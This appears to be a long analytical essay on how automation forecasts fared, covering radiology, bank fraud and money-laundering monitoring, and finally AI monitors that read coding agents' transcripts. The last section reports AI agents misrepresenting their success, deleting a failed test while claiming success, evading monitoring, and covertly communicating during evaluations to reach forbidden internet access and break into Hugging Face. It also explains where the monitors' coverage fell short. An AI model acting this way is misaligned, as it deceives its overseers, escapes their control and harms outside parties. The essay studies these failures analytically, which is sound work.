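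Projections also point to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to the CNN article *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The article doesn't say whether this covers only doctors or also the technologists who take the images. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the American College of Radiology, the profession's own association, forecast 26% growth in the supply of radiologists over 30 years. That is only about 0.8% a year, and a forecast of supply is weak evidence of how many radiologists hospitals will need.

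Some reports of shortages concern imaging technologists, whom Hinton's forecast did not cover. For example, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) estimate in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has 600 too few of these technologists.

Hospitals kept training radiologists, and in 2025 they offered a record 1,208 residency (specialist training) places. A radiology residency takes four years, so if hospitals had filled none of the roughly 1,100 places a year from 2017 onwards, six graduating classes would have been missing by the end of 2026. That would have meant about 6,600 fewer radiologists, almost as many as the number of positions already open.

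The advice was wrong after both five and ten years, but it could still prove right for some of the people it was meant for, because a doctor who began training in 2016 may work into the 2050s.

### Why better reading did not cut jobs

Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Even software that read images perfectly would have freed only about a third of their time. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images, so the share of time spent reading varies widely.

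Demand for scans also grew, with radiology caseloads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to radiology journal figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The table combines this growth with the time software might save. It assumes that all of a radiologist's work grows in proportion to the number of scans, and that software shortens reading by 30.7%, as RADAR did for radiologists in its test. The last column gives the saving that would have cancelled out the growth.

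| Share of time spent reading | Change in total hours | Cut in reading time needed to keep hours level |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 11% more | 56% |
| 60% | 2% more | 33% |
| 90% | 10% fewer | 22% |

Few hospitals had anything as good as RADAR during those years, so the growth in scans probably outweighed the savings from AI almost everywhere. If the software spreads, radiologists who do little besides read scans are the most exposed.

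Reading scans faster can increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one hospital in Vancouver became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa found that no radiologists lost their jobs.

The same effect doesn't explain the growth in the decade after 2016 well, because AI had done little to make reading scans cheaper. Only about half of US radiologists use AI, and in a 2025 survey, 19% of respondents who had started using or piloting it in radiology reported a high degree of success. An ageing population and wider health insurance probably account for more of the growth.

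The savings were small largely because the products were narrow. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,041 AI devices for radiology, but about 60% of the models dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A radiologist with a tool for finding lung nodules must still check the rest of the chest. The tools can save a lot of time on particular tasks. According to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), one that measures kidneys saves a Mayo Clinic radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination.

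This limit is weakening. Developers now build foundation models, which learn from large unlabelled collections and can handle many tasks. Researchers tested Merlin, a foundation model for CT scans, on more than 750 tasks (NIH, *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments*). In September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray products based on such a model (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Software that drafts the radiologist's report is at an earlier stage. Two products have the FDA's breakthrough device designation, which speeds up review but does not allow a company to sell them (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026; *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

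Even as software improves, rules on payment, licensing and liability limit its use without a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A few products are allowed to work without a doctor, including IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. But clinics may use it only for adults not already diagnosed with the disease, it has to reject poor images, and its maker compensates clinics for damage caused by its errors.

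No data show how many jobs these rules have protected. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes and disputes this view. Until about 2025, the narrowness of the products was probably a bigger obstacle to replacement than the rules, since hardly any software could do a whole reading. As that changes, the rules will matter more. They require a physician's signature, but they don't prevent software from reducing the time the physician needs to reach a conclusion.

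| Stage | AI image reading outside breast screening, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes, for a long list of findings |
| Works in the field | For some findings, often less accurately at new hospitals |
| Is widely adopted | About half of US radiologists use some AI |
| Cuts human hours per item | For some tasks |
| Cuts total human hours | No |
| Removes the human from the decision | Only in rare cases such as retinal photographs |

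### What Hinton says he meant

In 2025, Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected radiologists and AI together to do most image interpretation within a few years.

Hinton's original wording partly supports the view that his forecast was only about reading images. "Do better than radiologists" can mean better at reading images, and his reason, that software learns from more examples, fits that meaning. But "stop training radiologists" and "plenty of radiologists already" are about how many doctors a country needs. He also repeated the forecast to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, comparing anyone who works as a radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. The comparison suggests he did not expect radiologists to keep most of their other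 work.

Getting the timing wrong also matters more than it may seem, because becoming a specialised radiologist in the US takes ten or eleven years after college, and a student needs to know what will happen by a particular date. According to The New Republic, Hinton predicted in 2023 that deep learning would equal radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038.

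By June 2026 Hinton was more critical of himself, calling the forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had overlooked that cheaper reading would lead to more scans, and he had known too little about the job. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not much like people and spent his days interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

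In the same interview, Hinton recalled making the forecast in a lecture at a hospital, not as a public statement. He had also told Mukherjee that he said it at a hospital, so he may have made it more than once. But the Toronto conference was public. University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) describes Hinton and two other leading researchers receiving awards there from the premier of Ontario. Neither of the other two researchers challenged the forecast on stage, according to Gans.

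### Who acted on the forecast

Some students seem to have taken the advice. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that he knew "at least a few people" who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worried the same fears would put off medical students and worsen the shortage. These are anecdotes, and the record number of residency places doesn't show whether the predictions kept some students from applying.

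In 2016, prompted partly by the warning, the Mayo Clinic's radiology leaders set up a group to study what AI might do to their work. The department later built a 40-person AI team while hiring more radiologists.

### What the survival of radiologists signals

People have called radiologists the canary in the coal mine for AI and jobs. Gans reasons that a dead canary is an ambiguous signal, because something other than gas may have killed it, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. Similarly, a collapse in radiology would not have proved that other jobs would disappear, because radiology's central task suited AI unusually well. He argues that radiology's survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere, though he does not consider it a perfect signal.

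Radiology can indicate how automation will affect other jobs only if those jobs face similar conditions. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that they do not, because the law protects radiologists in ways that it does not protect most workers. Patients could not legally use any of ten randomly sampled AI radiology products without a professional. Only one product had a billing code, and clinics could use that code only when a person also did some of the work. A commenter replied that hospitals would be the likely buyers of software that replaced radiologists, and that the law may be strict partly because the software is not yet good enough.

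Content moderation, which requires no licence, has been automated much further than radiology. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Mousa. Those shares don't measure how many hours people still work, but they are evidence that companies will let software decide when the law allows it and a single mistake has minor consequences. Watching AI agents doesn't require a licence either, so that work lacks one of the protections radiologists have had.

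The timing also weakens the canary argument. Software that can check most of an abdomen, and chatbots with nearly expert accuracy on hard cases, appeared only in 2025 and 2026. For most of the decade, radiologists competed with much weaker products. This is the best argument for calling Hinton's forecast late rather than false. Knowable Magazine similarly judges that he misread the job market but was right about how well software would perform.

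However, some people made better forecasts without knowing how fast the software would improve. Gans and his co-authors looked at what radiologists do and, in their book *Prediction Machines*, listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. The radiologist John Mongan says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters who expected replacement "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

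Calling a forecast late is useful only with a new date, because without one the forecast can't be proved wrong. Hinton's revised range ends in 2038, and it concerns how well software reads scans, not how many radiologists have jobs. A sustained fall in radiologists' pay, or a decision by Medicare to pay for scans that no physician has read, would be an early sign that automating the reading of scans is also reducing the need for radiologists.

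## Watching payments: card fraud and money laundering

Banks check the same payments for card fraud, which means spending a cardholder's money without permission, and money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime through accounts to hide where they came from. For both, banks began with fixed rules and later tried machine learning, but fraud checks have become more automated than laundering checks. Fraud software declines a suspicious card payment in a fraction of a second, before any employee has seen it. A laundering alert usually still goes to an investigator, and the report that may follow can take days of work.

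The same institutions monitor payments for card fraud and money laundering, using much of the same data, so comparing the two helps to separate the quality of the software from the conditions in which people use it.

### How software decides on a card payment

When a customer taps a card, the shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuer has a second or two to answer. Its fraud model compares the payment with the customer's past spending and with recent fraud elsewhere, and produces a score. An expensive purchase in a country the customer has never visited raises the score, while a visit to the usual supermarket lowers it. If the score is above the bank's threshold, the software declines the payment. Many banks then text the customer to ask whether they made the purchase. A "yes" lets the customer try again, and either answer gives the bank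 a labelled example for training the next model.

In *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp put fraud at about one card transaction in a thousand, fifty times Axelsson's base rate for network break-ins. They concluded that a model has to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Approving every payment would already achieve that, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects fraud.

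Suppose a model catches 70% of fraud and wrongly declines one good payment in 1,000. In a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, it would stop 700 frauds and decline 999 good payments, so about 41% of its declines would be correct. With the same false-alarm rate, only about 2% of the alarms at Axelsson's site were real. A customer who made 500 payments a year would have a good payment declined about once every two years.

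### Mellon Bank's neural network

Until 1993, Mellon Bank's software flagged card transactions by fixed rules, such as more than four purchases on one account in a day. The rules did not account for holidays or the habits of individual customers. The bank then installed a neural network from a company called Nestor, which learned from examples of ordinary and fraudulent activity and gave each account a risk score. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported the results after seven months. The last row of the table is calculated from the others, assuming a seven-day week.

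| | Fixed rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged per day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
| Calls to cardholders per day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | 1 a week | 4 a day |
| Calls per fraud found | 1,050 | 30 |

Investigators had fewer flags to sort through but made only a fifth fewer calls. Most of the benefit came from finding 28 times as much fraud with nearly the same effort. The software also cut the time an account stayed blocked before an investigator looked at it from 11 days to two. Blocking was therefore already automatic in a sense, but undoing a mistaken block was slow.

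Sushmito Ghosh and Nestor's Douglas Reilly described the technology in a 1994 paper, *Credit card fraud detection with a neural-network*. They trained the network on labelled transactions from a card issuer and tested it on all account activity in a later two-month period. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rules did, with one-twentieth of the false alarms. In daily use at Mellon, the increase in fraud found was larger than in the test, but flags fell by only 60%, compared with the test's 95% drop in false alarms. This may be because the bank chose a lower threshold, accepting more false alarms to catch more fraud.

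This is an unusual case of a laboratory result holding up in the field. The test used every transaction in the period, so the base rate was realistic, and the bank could see within weeks whether the new flags were right.

### From a call list to four billion cards

Nestor's main competitor was HNC, a Californian company whose president said its networks had first learned to detect tanks hidden among boulders and trees. HNC introduced its product Falcon in September 1992 and said it estimated the probability of fraud for each card authorisation in real time (HNC 1993). Falcon cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and HNC and its users said it typically paid for itself within a year. In 1993 it covered almost 25 million accounts. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *HNC Updates Falcon Card Fraud System*.

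The early versions still relied on a person to act on the score. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* says Falcon attached reasons to its scores to help analysts act. In 1992, banks began pooling their fraud records to train Falcon. Machine Learning Times calls this a radical move for competitors and attributes it to a crisis in which almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent. That share looks several times too high, since FICO's *Payment Fraud, Then and Now* puts US fraud losses in 1992 at 0.18% of spending. FICO, which bought HNC about ten years after Falcon's launch, now says the software protects more than 4 billion cards and over 10,000 institutions contribute data.

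By 2012, FICO's figure for US losses had fallen to 5.2 cents per $100. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports the company's claim that Falcon cuts fraud losses by 50 to 70%. The fall in US losses is large enough to fit that claim, and chip cards cannot explain it because US banks had issued few of them by 2012. But banks also introduced printed security codes and began asking customers to activate new cards by phone, so the software does not account for the whole fall. Fraud also continued, and the Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, estimated worldwide card losses at about $34 billion in 2023, or between 6 and 7 cents per $100.

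These figures don't show whether banks employ fewer people on fraud than before. Staff still handle disputed payments, investigate organised fraud and adjust the models. But the number of payments can now grow enormously without anybody having to look at each suspicious one.

### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

In most countries the law requires banks to look for money laundering and report what they find suspicious. Matthew Redhead, who worked on financial crime at HSBC for seven years, interviewed investigators, regulators and police about the process. In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), he writes that it typically begins with a rule. For example, a bank might flag a customer who makes several cash deposits in a week, each just below the $10,000 at which US banks must report cash to the government.

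The rule creates an alert, and an investigator looks at the customer's history and stated business. Repeated deposits may be easy to explain for a restaurant that banks its takings every evening, but not for a student with no known income. The investigator then closes the alert, refers the customer to colleagues for a closer background check, or files a suspicious activity report. The report goes to a government intelligence unit, which in the US is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Police and prosecutors can then use it, though the money has often been moved elsewhere by that point.

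Banks know their customers reasonably well but not what laundering looks like in their data. An investigation specialist told Redhead that sanctions matches can be checked and fraud victims phone the bank, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". A broad rule flags many innocent customers, while a narrow one misses criminals who behave slightly differently. Criminals can also spread their transactions over several banks so that no bank sees the whole pattern, and privacy law makes it hard for banks to combine what they know.

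### How many alerts are false

People who sell or buy monitoring software often say that 90 to 95% of money laundering alerts are false. Furst attributes the figure to the consultancy PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a 2017 guest post on a vendor's blog. It probably comes from a September 2010 PwC paper on tuning such systems. Redhead cites that paper along with later estimates from three other consultancies. He gives a range of about 70 to 95%, and his interviewees most often said 80 to 90%.

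The most informative count comes from a survey of US banks in the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts. This roughly supports the common claim, but one report can cover several alerts, and some reports start with a tip from branch staff. The rate also varies widely between types of banking. In a survey by the consultancy EY that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a report, compared with 0.2% in capital markets.

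These so-called false-positive rates describe precision, and they are based on investigators' decisions rather than ground truth. An alert counts as false if an investigator dismissed it, so the false alarms can include launderers who had a convincing explanation, and the successes can include customers who were wrongly suspected. Redhead notes that suspicions raised by branch staff lead to reports 50 to 60% of the time, much more often than computer alerts do. Staff may know more about the customer, or investigators may be more willing to believe a colleague.

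There is little better documentation of what happens after a report is filed. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that share applied to all 640,000 reports, there would be one follow-up for every 625 alerts. These figures understate how useful reports are, since police can search the database without contacting the bank. But the government's own evidence tends to overstate it. According to ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the investigations that US tax authorities recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. Banks and other firms file about 25 million reports a year, mostly routine ones about large cash transactions, so many suspects would have a filing whether or not it helped catch them. FinCEN has also advertised an "effectiveness" of over 90%, which the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of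 the system, traced to a survey of law enforcement officials about whether they valued the data.

### What machine learning did at HSBC

HSBC has published more results than most banks. It worked with Google to develop a model that learns from customers' data which activity is suspicious, instead of following fixed rules. Celent's *Cloud-Based Financial Crime Detection at Scale* says HSBC began using the model in the UK in the second half of 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore a year later. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* says the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month, finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, and has 60% fewer false positives. An HSBC post on the website of Google Cloud, which now sells the system to other banks, gives the 60% as a reduction in alerts rather than false positives.

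"Financial crime" in these statements seems to mean activity that the bank considered suspicious. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports that HSBC's head of financial crime risk models told a conference the model had found more than twice as many reportable cases as the old rules. Neither courts nor police confirmed those cases. The improvement in precision would still be large. If the old rules produced 4 reports per 100 alerts, the new model would produce 8 to 16 reports from 40 alerts, raising the share of alerts that led to reports from 4% to between 20% and 40%.

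HSBC may still need as many investigators, because a justified alert takes much more work than a false one: someone has to write the report. Another Bank Policy Institute survey found that completing a report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The table applies HSBC's 60% cut in alerts and a doubling of reports to an imaginary bank, assuming that dismissing an alert takes one hour.

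| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reports filed | 40 | 80 |
| Total hours if a report takes 21.4 hours | 1,816 | 2,032 |
| Total hours if a report takes 2.1 hours | 1,044 | 488 |

The better model increases the total work by 12% under the banks' estimate but halves it under FinCEN's. Both sides have an incentive to favor their own estimates, since banks want the government to reduce the burden and the government has to justify imposing it. Until someone measures these hours independently, fewer alerts are weak evidence of reduced staffing.

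HSBC's model also works much more slowly than card scoring. It cut the time needed to analyse the bank's transactions from several weeks to a few days, which is fast enough for writing reports but far too slow for stopping payments.

### AI agents on laundering alerts

AI agents could shorten the investigation itself, where most of the money goes. A specialist at one software vendor estimated for Redhead that handling accounts for over 90% of an alert's cost. An agent can collect the customer's records, search for news about the people they pay, and draft the explanation the bank must keep. According to *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), First National Bank of Omaha says agents halve the time needed to research alerts, including those for laundering and fraud.

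Some vendors claim much more. Bretton AI (2026) says its agents complete first-level alert reviews, leaving escalated cases to people. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents resolve up to 95% of alerts and cut review time by 83%. But Castellum.AI's alerts come from checking names against news reports and lists of sanctioned people and politicians. The usual task is to decide whether a customer called Maria Garcia is the Maria Garcia on the list, and a date of birth often settles it. This is different from deciding whether a company's payments make commercial sense.

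In December 2026, Bretton AI published a test of that second job in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026). The company gave 79 first-level investigations to 14 AI models. A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and wrote an accurate record that a bank could defend. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 43%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 37% and GPT-6 Astra at 34%. In 24 of the cases, no model passed. The average pass rate was 13% on cases involving ten or more counterparties.

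The pass rate does not measure how much laundering the models caught, although Randall concludes that AI "catches less than half". On average, the models made the same decision as human analysts 65% of the time, and 28% of attempts also met the standard for the written record. More than half of the attempts with the right decision therefore failed because of the record. In most of the remaining errors, a model had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion. Eight of the 14 models missed cases that needed escalation more often than they escalated harmless ones, and missed cases are more dangerous for a bank.

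The test's figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. The test used analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so a model that was right about a customer when the analyst was wrong would have been marked wrong. Knowing how often two analysts agree on the same case would help. Bretton AI also sells its own agents to banks, so it benefits if general-purpose models do badly without a specialised product around them. Even so, the test covers recent models on a realistic task, and its results are evidence against the idea that a bank could hand its alerts to an unmodified model.

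The larger banks have not announced plans to do so. HSBC (2026) plans to use agents against financial crime and expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk, but its chief executive promised to keep "human judgement, decision-making, and accountability at the core". The protection this offers depends on how carefully the humans look. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about employees who stop noticing mistakes because the AI is usually right. This is the automation bias seen in the phishing trial, and it would be harder to detect in laundering work, where a wrongly closed alert seldom comes to light.

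### Why fraud scoring got further

The table scores both jobs on the six stages. The right-hand column covers only learned models and agents, because almost every large bank already uses rules.

| Stage | Card-fraud scoring | Machine learning for laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes | Unclear, since analysts' decisions serve as the answers |
| Works in the field | Yes | Yes, by HSBC's account |
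| Is widely adopted | Yes, by most of the largest issuers in the late 1990s | At some large banks |
| Cuts human hours per item | Yes | Yes, by banks' accounts |
| Cuts total human hours | Not shown | Not shown |
| Removes the human from the decision | Yes, for declining a payment | For some first-level reviews, by vendors' accounts |

Much of the difference comes from what banks learn afterwards. Cardholders complain within weeks about purchases they don't recognize, because it is their money. The bank uses every complaint to correct its model, and learns from the complaints how much fraud the model missed. In laundering, nobody on either side of the transaction has a reason to complain. The American Bankers Association says that a bank that files a report typically hears nothing more about it. A laundering model therefore learns mostly to imitate past investigators, including their mistakes.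 Fraud models also learn from records pooled by thousands of institutions, while a laundering model usually has data on only one bank's part of a scheme.

A missed fraud and a wrong decline also cost the bank different amounts. The bank gains by declining a payment when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss from a missed fraud and c is the cost of a wrong decline. This is true when p is above c / (c + L). If a missed fraud costs $190 and a wrong decline costs $10, the bank should decline any payment with more than a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The bank can estimate all three numbers from its own records, and it keeps the money it saves.

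A wrongly declined card payment is easy to correct because the customer finds out at once. A wrong suspicion of laundering is harder to undo because US law forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed a report, so the customer doesn't know there is anything to challenge.

The bank also has to give reasons, which a score of 870 out of 999 does not provide. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* observes that assessments of a report's quality are based on whether the writing is clear and the narrative covers who did what, not on whether the report helped the police. Language models can now draft such narratives, removing an obstacle that earlier scoring models could not, but a well-written report can still be about an innocent customer.

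Penalties then discourage banks from accepting misses. Suppose an investigation costs $50 and each missed launderer adds $100,000 to the fines a bank can expect. Investigating pays whenever the chance of laundering is above 1 in 2,000, so a bank with an excellent model would still investigate thousands of innocent customers. In practice, regulators punish a bad programme more than a single miss, but the effect is the same. Redhead describes US cases in which FinCEN fined banks for capping alerts at the number their existing investigators could handle. No regulator fines a bank for wasting investigators' time. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a bank-industry representative told the US Senate in 2018 that examiners judged banks by figures such as the number of alerts and reports, without considering their successes against crime.

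TD Bank's case shows why regulators distrust monitoring that covers too little. The Business of Getting Paid recounts that the bank paid a $1.8 billion penalty for failures that let criminals move $670 million through it from 2019 to 2023. When the bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, the US Justice Department said that its automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for about six years, some $18.3 trillion, while executives held the compliance budget flat. The software never examined those transactions, so they produced no false alerts, and such a gap can look like efficiency in the bank's own statistics.

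Fraud and laundering differ in all of these causes at once, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes. Name screening offers a partial test because it shares the legal duties and heavy penalties of laundering work, but an investigator can usually establish whether a match is real. If Castellum.AI's figures are even roughly right, agents have advanced furthest where the answer is easiest to check, despite the penalties. That suggests missing ground truth is the larger obstacle, although a single vendor's claim is weak evidence.

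### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to reconsider the incentives. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed reforming the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks must run, and several banking regulators issued matching proposals. The Federal Reserve followed in July. Under its proposal, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank could then worry less about each alert it chose not to investigate.

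The proposals also encourage banks to use AI. A bank that experimented responsibly would face no additional enforcement risk solely for using new technology, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains. But regulators would treat the use of AI merely as a point in a bank's favour, and an article on Mondaq warns banks not to regard it as a safe harbour. A bank whose agent closed the wrong alerts would still be accountable for the result. The rules were still proposals in late October 2026. FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after the final version, according to Paul Weiss, so the rules could have little effect before late 2027.

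The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority is due to supervise about 40 financial firms directly from 2028. *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026), by the vendor Sayari, expects it to scrutinise how well firms decide on alerts. The EU's anti-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from July 2027, lets firms use AI but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions such as refusing or dropping a customer. That would not prevent software from closing an alert and taking no action against the customer, which is how most alerts end.

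If agents make suspicious activity reports easier to write, banks would save labour on each one, but the authorities may receive more of them, leaving police with more to read. US institutions already filed 4.7 million in fiscal 2024, or 12,870 a day. A specialist interviewed by Thomson Reuters expects agents to guarantee more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer" ones, with a surge over the next two to four years.

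Two smaller changes address the lack of feedback. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a payment or the source of their money, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority are working with the American Bankers Association on a pilot to tell banks more about what happened to their reports. With enough of this feedback, banks could begin to train laundering models on confirmed outcomes, as they have done with fraud models since the early 1990s.

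## AI monitors reading the work of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Someone checking an AI agent has much more evidence than a money laundering investigator, who has to infer a customer's purpose from a list of payments. The agent leaves a log of its work, which for a coding agent typically includes the files it opened, the commands it ran and its messages to the user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is called the chain of thought. The complete log of one task is called a transcript, or trajectory.

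The amount of text agents produce makes their work hard to check. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If checking an agent's work took a tenth as long as the work itself, employees would spend almost a third of their day checking.

AI companies use AI monitors to read transcripts of AI agents' work. A monitor receives a transcript and a description of the behaviour to look for, and returns a score or a severity level. People then review the transcripts that exceed a threshold. Tests of these monitors focus heavily on reward hacking and sandbagging. In reward hacking, an agent cheats to get a good score, for instance by changing the program that grades its work. In sandbagging, it hides what it can do, perhaps because a dangerous ability would count against it. Security teams also use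 AI to triage alerts, but they are usually looking for human intruders, whereas an AI agent may run on the same model as its monitor.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. It had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from red-teaming, in which employees provoke misbehaviour as a test.

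A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which one or two reviewers could have handled even at an hour per alert. If the total was 20 million trajectories, the monitor flagged one in every 20,000 for human review. No company could pay people to read all 20 million, so the monitor, like intrusion detection, allowed a check that would not otherwise have happened.

A low alert count, or the absence of top-level alerts, can mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor rarely noticed. To find out which, OpenAI would need to know what happened in the trajectories that the monitor passed, for example by having people carefully read a random sample. But if serious misbehaviour occurred once in 100,000 trajectories, they would have to read about 300,000 to be 95% sure of including at least one case.

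OpenAI offered some evidence about misses. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, along with others that they might not have reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, flagging all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 74% of such cases. With 100 reports, the figure would be 97%. Both figures cover only misbehaviour that busy employees noticed, which is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to detect. The share of red-team cases that the monitor caught would be more informative, because the testers know what misbehaviour they provoked.

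An outside study suggests that milder misbehaviour is far more common than the behaviour that triggered OpenAI's alerts. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to update, then reported that the tests were converted.

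At a rate of 2%, 20 million trajectories would contain 400,000 cases of each behaviour, compared with OpenAI's 1,000 alerts. The 2% rate and the alert count cover different agents and users, and OpenAI may require much worse conduct for a moderate alert. Still, the gap is too large to treat the alert count as a measure of how often the agents misbehaved.

### Gaps in coverage

OpenAI's disclosures later in 2026 showed that some serious misbehaviour had occurred where its monitoring was weak. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. Many existing controls judged one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to an outcome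 nobody would approve.

OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the same failures had shaped the safeguards, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

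On 20 July, OpenAI also stated that it had observed no serious circumvention involving the redeployed model since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators linked unusual activity on the company's own network to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents had carried out both during cybersecurity evaluations.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. The first message dates from 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, 68 days later. An internal team had seen some of the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those findings were. A better detector would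 not have solved that part of the problem, because the team had already detected some of the activity and the information did not reach the people who had to decide.

The evaluations also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the failure resembles TD Bank's, where the monitoring software never examined most of the payments. But OpenAI made this judgement after the event. It also used hindsight to make the monitor in its retrospective analysis more sensitive to the behaviours involved. That monitor's results therefore can't show what it would have caught at the time.

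Even where monitoring was in place, coverage was incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, each sent a researcher to audit OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of the traffic from internal agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was eligible for monitoring. But about 10% of that eligible traffic went unmonitored between May and July, which implies that the monitor read about 89% of these agents' traffic. For a wider group of internal agents running on OpenAI's most capable models, between 75% and 94% of traffic was eligible.

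The 10% figure is uncertain because OpenAI's records did not allow an exact calculation. OpenAI had found the gap before the audit and fixed it during the audit, but the auditors did not evaluate the company's later claim to have fixed everything they identified. A 10% gap would hardly affect an estimate of how often agents cheat, provided the missing traffic was typical, but it matters much more if the aim is to stop one dangerous act.

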